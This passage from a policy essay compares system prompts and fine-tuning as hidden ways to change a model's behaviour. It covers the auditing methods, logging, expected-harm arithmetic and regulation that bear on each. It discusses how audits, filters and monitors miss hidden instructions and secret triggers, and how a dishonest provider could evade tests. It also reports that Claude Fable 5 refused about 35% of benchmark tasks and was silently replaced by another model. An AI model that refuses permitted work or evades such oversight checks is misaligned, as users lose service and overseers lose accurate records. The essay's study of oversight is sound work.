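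Here $f(q_i)$ is the system's reply to question $q_i$, and $g$ turns it into a vector. These distances place each system at a point on a map with a few dimensions. A classifier learns which regions of the map contain systems with the hidden property, then classifies the new system by its position.

The fine-tuning test used 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them trained partly on questions and answers about politics. The system prompt test used 100 assistants with different personas, half of which had a one-sentence instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. The retrieval test used 120 chatbots built for a fictional company, half of which had access to confidential finance or personnel documents.

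The table shows the percentage of systems that one standard classifier, a random forest, identified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Hidden difference | 1 question | 10 questions | 25 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in the fine-tuning data | 70 | 80 | 86 | 88 |
| One sentence in the system prompt | 61 | 75 | 87 | 96 |
| Access to confidential documents | 83 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

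Retrieved documents were the easiest to detect, probably because they contained invented facts that the model could not otherwise have known. With ten questions or fewer, all four classifiers detected fine-tuning better than system prompts, but with 100 questions, the order depended on the classifier. A linear classifier identified 100% of the prompted systems and 89% of the fine-tuned ones, while one that copies the label of the nearest known system identified 85% and 90%.

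This is only a rough comparison of the channels. The fine-tuning test used a different model from the other two, and for some of its politics models, only a tenth of the training examples involved politics. A fairer test would give one model the same bias through a prompt and through fine-tuning. Each test also used a separate yes-or-no question, and none required the classifier to decide whether a prompt or fine-tuning had caused the behavior.

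The auditor also needs a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers trained the classifiers on at least 70 systems with known labels and chose questions relevant to the hidden difference. A regulator investigating the signal booster would need dozens of assistants known to promote it and dozens known not to.

A question that doesn't touch on the difference reveals little about it. If a share $\rho$ of the possible questions reveals nothing, the chance that $m$ random questions all reveal nothing is $\rho^m$. Helm and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at 0.48 for fine-tuning, 0.41 for system prompts and 0.69 for retrieval, using question sets designed so that half the questions were relevant. The chance that ten random questions from any of these sets would all reveal nothing is less than 3%. For a behavior with a rare trigger, however, $\rho$ would be close to 1, and random questions would fail as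 they do in other output tests.

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model doesn't need the labeled collection. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service under test and 100 times to their own copy. They scored every reply by how predictable its words were to the trusted copy, then ranked the service's reply among the copy's 100 replies to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, the service's replies are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so too many near the top, bottom or middle is a sign that the service doesn't match the copy.

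The researchers varied the share of calls that a dishonest provider sent to an altered model, from none to all. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt designed to disable safeguards, the test detected it 86–90% of the time on average across those shares. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples before training finished its first pass through the data. It largely missed models compressed by storing their weights as 8-bit numbers.

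Like Helm and colleagues' method, this one works on both channels but does not distinguish them. It requires open weights, so nobody outside Anthropic could have used it on Claude Fable 5. Even if someone had a trusted copy, a sample of 100 ordinary prompts would have had only a 3% chance of including one that the hidden safeguards affected.

The company under audit can also read the auditor's questions. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary prompts partly so that a dishonest provider could not recognize the test and answer it with the genuine model, though they did not try the method on a provider that knew how it worked. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules on storing prompts would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

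The same article also reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the system switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the reply. An auditor who saved only the replies would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

Prompts are again easier to monitor if the company cooperates, because it can quickly send the auditor its system prompt, while few companies would hand over their weights. The auditor would still have to check that the application uses that prompt. If she has access to the same model, she could run the prompt on it and compare the replies with the application's.

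### Weights that run on other people's machines

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer doesn't receive the prompts or see the outputs, so it cannot filter prompts, log them or replay a call. A stranger could tell the model in plain English, in every system prompt, to give harmful advice without the developer ever finding out.

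Fine-tuned versions can be easier for the developer to examine than prompts, because people often publish them, as with the thousands of versions of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face. The developer can download such a version, subtract its own original weights and look for what changed. It can also ask the model what it learned, using an adapter like the one Goel and colleagues trained. The asymmetry therefore reverses for the developer, since a prompt leaves it nothing to inspect. If the person who made the fine-tuned version keeps it private, the developer can't inspect that either.

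Someone who runs the model on a computer she controls can read the whole prompt and record every activation, and no provider can add hidden text. But if she downloaded a version that someone else fine-tuned, she may not have the training data or a record of which base model it came from. She then has to rely on checks of the weights and activations to find out what fine-tuning changed. Prompts are still easier for her to inspect than fine-tuning, though these checks make the asymmetry weaker than stated in premise 3.

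### How long a prompt stays readable

Even a hosting provider can read old prompts only if it has kept them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it required prompts and replies to be stored for at least 30 days. It would then delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping them longer. The rule also applied to customers who used the model through another company's cloud service. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode existing agreements not to store data.

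Businesses objected, and Anthropic changed the policy in September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic says gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier. OpenAI intends it to monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts or the model's replies.

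If these systems work as the companies describe, a provider can still block a harmful prompt during the call. But without the saved text, it cannot later replay the call, delete sentences from the prompt to find which ones caused the behavior, or search old traffic with a better filter. The business may have its own logs, but a business that wanted to hide an instruction would have little reason to keep them.

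A fine-tuned shift can even be easier to investigate than a prompted one if the prompts have been deleted. Suppose a customer complains in June about advice the broadband assistant gave her in March. If the provider deleted the prompts after 30 days and the company kept no logs, nobody can read the instruction the assistant received. If the company had used fine-tuning instead, the provider would probably still have the weights, and an investigator could ask the same model the customer's question.

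Encrypted inference would restrict access during the call as well. In one design, the customer's device encrypts the prompt and only a sealed part of the server's hardware can decrypt it, so the provider's staff cannot read it. The provider could run an automated filter inside the sealed hardware, but staff could not read a blocked prompt to check whether the filter was wrong.

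## Whether a difference in visibility justifies different rules

Suppose a hosting provider can find harmful prompts more reliably than harmful fine-tunes. According to premise 5, regulators and companies may then be stricter about fine-tuning even when it does no more harm than prompting. They could inspect fine-tuned models more often, punish misuse more heavily or ban some kinds of fine-tuning. A ban needs more justification than an inspection because it takes away a tool that an honest company may depend on, while an inspection only takes up some of the company's time and money.

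### Reasons to be stricter about fine-tuning

A behavior change made by fine-tuning can continue long after a check has missed it. If the provider audits the broadband company's assistant once, before release, and finds nothing wrong, the assistant can go on recommending boosters until somebody complains. A filter on prompts runs with every call, so it can catch on a later call what it missed on an earlier one.

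However, a filter that misses the sales instruction once will probably keep missing it. A fine-tuned model's weights also stay the same, so a provider can audit them again whenever its methods improve. Persistence is therefore a good reason to re-audit fine-tuned models rather than forbid them.

Responsibility can also be harder to trace when a behavior comes from the weights. A dated record of prompts shows when the sales instruction appeared, and the company can usually find out who wrote it. A behavior in the weights might come from the company's rewritten support chats, a dataset it bought or the provider's own training, so the company can plausibly claim that it never intended the result.

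Prompts can have the same problem, because several parties write them. Neumann and colleagues point out that these parties often cannot see one another's instructions, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable when the instructions conflict. A fine-tuning job, by contrast, has a customer account, a date and a training file. Requiring the customer to keep the file and the provider to keep both sets of weights would preserve much of the evidence without restricting fine-tuning.

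A fine-tuned shift is harder to remove than a prompted one, even with better records. Deleting a sentence from a prompt takes minutes, but to remove one learned behavior and keep the rest, a company usually has to train and test a new model. It can go back to the base model in the meantime, but OpenAI's customers will soon be unable to retrain their models with OpenAI. A customer that discovers a fault in its fine-tuned model in February 2027 will have to tolerate it, try to suppress it with a prompt or give up the model. This is a good reason to test fine-tuned models thoroughly before release.

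Low detection rates also weaken deterrence. A company deciding whether to cheat will consider the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose overseers eventually find 70% of harmful prompts and 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes. The second figure is the best detection rate in Egler and colleagues' audits at 1% false positives. The fine for a harmful fine-tune would then have to be about 25% higher (0.70/0.562 ≈ 1.25) to deter equally well. On these figures, the difference in visibility would justify that increase, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

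An older argument for caution about fine-tuning applies regardless of visibility. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the model's safeguards, though less severely. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI plans to shut down its fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026. But a company that fine-tunes for a harmless purpose still has little reason to look for damage, so someone should test the result. The brief advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models than on whether the models are open or closed.

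### Reasons to treat both channels alike

If the law is meant to protect the broadband customer, it seems arbitrary for her protection to depend on whether the company put its sales policy in a prompt or fine-tuned the model to follow it.

Inspectors can, however, treat two activities differently without caring more about one set of victims. Tax offices tend to look harder at businesses that take cash than at employees whose employers report their pay, although a dollar of undeclared income costs the treasury the same in both cases. Fine-tuning is harder to see than prompting, so the same reasoning is a good defense of extra inspections for it. It does not support a looser standard of conduct for prompts, just as employees whose pay is reported must still declare their income in full.

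Stricter rules for fine-tuning may also move misuse into prompts. A company that expects an audit of its training file can put the sales pitch in the system prompt, and can word it less directly if a filter would recognize a direct instruction. Supporters of stricter rules could call this progress, because overseers are more likely to catch misuse in a prompt than in fine-tuning. Whether they are right depends on which prompts the company would write. The company could also avoid the provider's checks by fine-tuning an open model on its own computers.

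Honest customers would lose something too. Companies fine-tune models to teach them a house style or a language with little available data, and some do it to keep confidential examples out of their prompts. The best reply is that prompts can now do much of this. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this explanation for closing its service.

He also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI. Voss thinks a few specialized companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while most others have moved their effort into prompts, tools and tests. If Voss is right, a restriction on fine-tuning would have little effect on the average company but could seriously burden the companies that rely on it most.

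### Harmful calls before detection

The amount of harm depends on the choice of channel and the quality of the checks. Suppose the broadband company's assistant will handle $N = 10{,}000$ calls, and a harmful shift affects every call until someone finds it.

For a prompted shift, take the auditor who reads a random 1% of calls ($p = 0.01$) and cannot recognize 30% of harmful instructions ($b = 0.3$). An instruction in this blind spot affects all 10,000 calls. Any other instruction affects $1/p$, or 100, calls on average before the auditor finds it. The expected number of harmful calls is

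$$bN + \frac{1-b}{p} = 3{,}000 + 70 = 3{,}070$$

For a fine-tuned shift, suppose a single audit before release catches 56.2% of harmful models. A shift that the audit catches affects no calls, and one that it misses affects them all:

$$(1 - 0.562)N = 4{,}380$$

On these figures, the prompted shift causes about 30% fewer harmful calls, which favors the argument from visibility. But the blind spot is an invented number, and it determines nearly the whole result. An auditor who read ten times as many calls would reduce the prompt total only from 3,070 to 3,007. If the blind spot were larger than about 0.43, the fine-tuned shift would cause fewer harmful calls.

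Nobody knows how large the blind spot is for real traffic, and it is probably larger for people trying to evade a rule. Content filters missed 97% of the prompts that Kim and colleagues built from biographical facts. With $b = 0.97$, the prompt total is about 9,700. A company that switched from a harmful fine-tune to such a prompt would more than double the expected number of harmful calls, so stricter rules for fine-tuning could increase that number.

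The audit figure is also uncertain. The set of tools that caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms would allow 5,470 harmful calls, and the order would then reverse only if the blind spot for prompts exceeded about 0.54. The attacks in Egler and colleagues' study came from earlier research, so the detection rate for unpublished attacks could be much lower.

The length of the deployment also matters. An audit can stop a harmful fine-tuned model before its first call, but an auditor of prompts has to read some affected calls to detect a harmful change. With the original figures, the fine-tuned shift causes fewer harmful calls than the prompted one if the assistant handles fewer than about 500 calls in total. A short-lived application, such as a chatbot for a weekend event, could handle fewer than that.

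Real overseers can also check the model's replies. Suppose the provider adds the same output monitor to both versions of the assistant. On each affected call, the monitor has a 1% chance of detecting a shift it can recognize, but it cannot recognize 20% of shifts. The table shows the expected number of harmful calls with this monitor and with one that can recognize every shift.

| Checks | Prompted shift | Fine-tuned shift |
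|---|---|---|
| Prompt auditor or fine-tuning audit only | 3,070 | 4,380 |
| With an output monitor that cannot recognize 20% of shifts | 666 | 911 |
| With an output monitor that can recognize every shift | 65 | 44 |

Adding the imperfect monitor prevents far more harm than moving every harmful shift from fine-tuning to prompts would. With the better monitor, the fine-tuned shift causes fewer harmful calls than the prompted one, because no shift lasts long and the audit stops more than half of the harmful models before release.

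The table's totals are based on the assumption that the output monitor's misses are unrelated to those of the other checks. At the opposite extreme, where the earlier check also missed every shift that the imperfect monitor cannot recognize, the totals in the second row rise to about 2,045 for the prompt and 2,024 for the fine-tune, and the choice of channel makes practically no difference. Some overlap is likely, because a behavior that depends on a rare trigger could easily escape both an audit and an output monitor.

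### False alarms

Stricter checks also stop more harmless work. A filter might screen a million calls, while an audit might cover a thousand fine-tuning jobs. Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of real queries, which would be 500 calls in a million, and an unknown share of those flags were correct. The improved probe in Google's tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 in a million. It would wrongly flag 67,000 if all the calls were harmless questions about computer security. An audit that wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs would stop only ten in a thousand.

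These numbers are hard to compare because wrongly refusing a call denies one customer an answer, while wrongly blocking a fine-tuning job can stop an entire product. If a thousand fine-tuned models would each have handled 10,000 calls, blocking ten of the models would leave 100,000 calls unanswered. That is 1% of all the calls, a higher share than either filter would wrongly refuse on ordinary traffic.

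A flagged fine-tuning job does not have to stay blocked, though. A specialist could review all ten in two working weeks by spending a day on each, but nobody can review thousands of flagged calls while customers wait. A prompt filter can also stop a whole product, because if it wrongly flags a company's system prompt, it will probably do so on every call.

Lowering the audit's threshold for flagging a job would bring little benefit. In Egler and colleagues' tests, allowing 5% false positives instead of 1% raised the best detection rate by only about four percentage points. A provider with 1,000 harmless jobs would wrongly flag 50 of them instead of 10.

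### Restricting by channel

The simplest policy would restrict fine-tuning, for example by requiring a license for each job, and leave prompts largely unrestricted. Providers could easily apply this rule because customers have to submit a fine-tuning job before it can affect anyone.

However, the rule would often restrict harmless changes and exempt harmful ones. A company that fine-tuned its assistant to write in a friendlier tone would need a license, while one that used a system prompt to sell useless boosters would not. Lawyers would also have to decide what counts as fine-tuning. A soft prompt is trained but doesn't change the model's weights, so a company could use one to avoid a rule about changed weights, even though no auditor could read the prompt.

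Some providers already restrict fine-tuning more than prompting. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of companies lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers could prompt both, but OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, and Anthropic only for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon. Google let customers fine-tune its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with safeguards in place. Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of their leading models without safeguards designed to withstand tampering, so anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune them.

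OpenAI is going further by closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will exclude the remaining customers in January 2027.

The closure has much the same effect as a strict rule against fine-tuning, but OpenAI's stated reasons are practical. OpenAI told developers, in an email quoted by Sawers, that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions, that prompts are "now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted email does not mention safety. A customer on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that the reason was a shortage of computing power. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI accepts the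 argument from visibility.

OpenAI is also closing a service that let developers store reusable prompts on its platform. The service will shut down on November 30, 2026, and OpenAI advises customers to move these prompts into their own application code. OpenAI will still receive the text with each call, but customers will need their own records of when a prompt changed.

### Restricting by effect

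A second policy would apply the same restrictions to any change with a given effect, such as raising the share of misleading sales advice above a limit. Consumer law generally works this way already, since a seller who misleads customers can be liable however it produced the advice. This policy would treat the two versions of the booster assistant alike, and a company could not avoid it by switching between prompts and fine-tuning.

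A rule that depends on a change's effect can't be applied until someone measures that effect. A model with a secret trigger would pass the usual tests, so the restrictions wouldn't apply to it. Measuring the effects of every small change would also be expensive, so regulators often look for a simpler indicator.

Enforcement of the European Union's AI Act relies on an indicator that can be far from the effect it represents. The law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to do things such as document the model and summarize its training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as the indicator, and assumes such a change when the modification uses more than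 a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Most fine-tuning is far below that threshold. Suppose the broadband company trains three times on 500 support chats of 1,000 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights would need about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations. If the original training took $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold would be $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, nearly four million times as many as the fine-tuning needs. A system prompt uses no training compute, so it could never reach the threshold.

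In practice, the Commission's test treats a small fine-tune and a prompt alike, because neither normally makes the company a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider and presents this as support for innovation. But computing power is a poor measure of how much behavior has changed. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities, even with fairly small datasets.

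A company that passes the threshold usually has to document only its changes and new training data. But if the model it modifies has systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a provider's own later fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set August 2, 2026 as the date it could start imposing fines.

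California's law on the most powerful models also combines computing power with a test of how much a model has changed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

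A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law's definitions and reporting duties do not mention system prompts, so it is unclear whether a major change to a prompt could count as a substantial modification. The broadband company would not be covered in any case, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

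One part of SB 53 does treat changes to weights and changes to prompts differently. Its list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state within 15 days, includes unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. It has no equivalent entry for unauthorized changes to a system prompt, such as the one that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in 2025. A prompt change that caused a death might still qualify under another entry, such as loss of control of the model, but a developer would have to show that the entry fits. If the harm were the same, it is hard to see why the law should make reporting more certain for a weight change than for a prompt change.

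### Setting one standard with different checks

A third policy would hold both channels to the same limit on risk but let the checks differ. For example, a regulator could require fewer than 1,000 expected harmful calls in every 10,000. In the earlier comparison, neither the prompt auditor nor the fine-tuning audit would meet this standard alone, but both channels would meet it with the imperfect output monitor, at 666 and 911 harmful calls. Without the monitor, the prompt auditor's blind spot could be no larger than about 9%, or the fine-tuning audit would have to catch at least 90% of harmful models.

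The checks could depend on what each channel makes possible. For prompts, a company might keep every version, run each new one on test questions and let the provider filter live calls. For fine-tuning, the company might keep the training file, and the provider might audit the model before release and again when its auditing methods improved. The broadband customer would have the same protection in both cases, and honest companies could still fine-tune.

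This policy's weakness is that it depends on miss rates nobody knows. Researchers can measure how often a check catches attacks they have built, but a company could meet the standard on those attacks and still miss a new kind. If regulators used optimistic estimates for prompts and pessimistic ones for fine-tuning, the policy would again restrict changes by channel. Regulators would need to test the checks for both channels against attackers who know how those checks work, and tighten the requirements when a check failed.

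Current United States procurement guidance contains parts of this approach. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out how federal agencies should buy language models that meet the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. When a vendor sells a model that another company developed, an agency may ask the vendor to disclose how it has changed the model's outputs. The memo's list of examples includes both system prompts and fine-tuning.

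The neutrality principle also depends on what the user can see, not on whether the developer used a prompt or fine-tuning. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A hidden system prompt that adds such judgments could therefore violate the principle, but fine-tuning that adds them might be allowed if the developer clearly disclosed it.

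The memo does less to ensure that the checks work equally well. It advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose weights, so an agency that learns of a fine-tune may be unable to inspect it. The information agencies must request includes a model's documentation and rules for acceptable use, but they can decide whether to ask about system prompts and fine-tuning. The memo will expire on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

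Neumann and colleagues see a different gap. The memo suggests that agencies request bias test results but does not require anyone to test what a disclosed system prompt does. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a vendor supplies a carefully worded prompt that expresses the right values while the model behaves otherwise. The European Union's voluntary code of practice is somewhat better in this respect, because teams testing the most capable models receive the system prompts under it, but it does not require developers to record changes to a prompt or repeat the tests afterwards. Neumann and colleagues recommend both, which would bring the checks on prompts closer to those a fine-tuned model needs.

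The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has proposed dividing the duties by role. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June 2026 draft sets separate terms for the company that develops a model, the one that operates it, the one that builds it into a product and the one that provides the service. This makes sense because each of them can see different things. But the draft still makes contractors largely responsible for ensuring that their AI suppliers comply, including suppliers that may not know they are working on a federal contract. Such a contractor could hand over its own system prompt the same day but might have no right to ask whether its supplier had fine-tuned the model.
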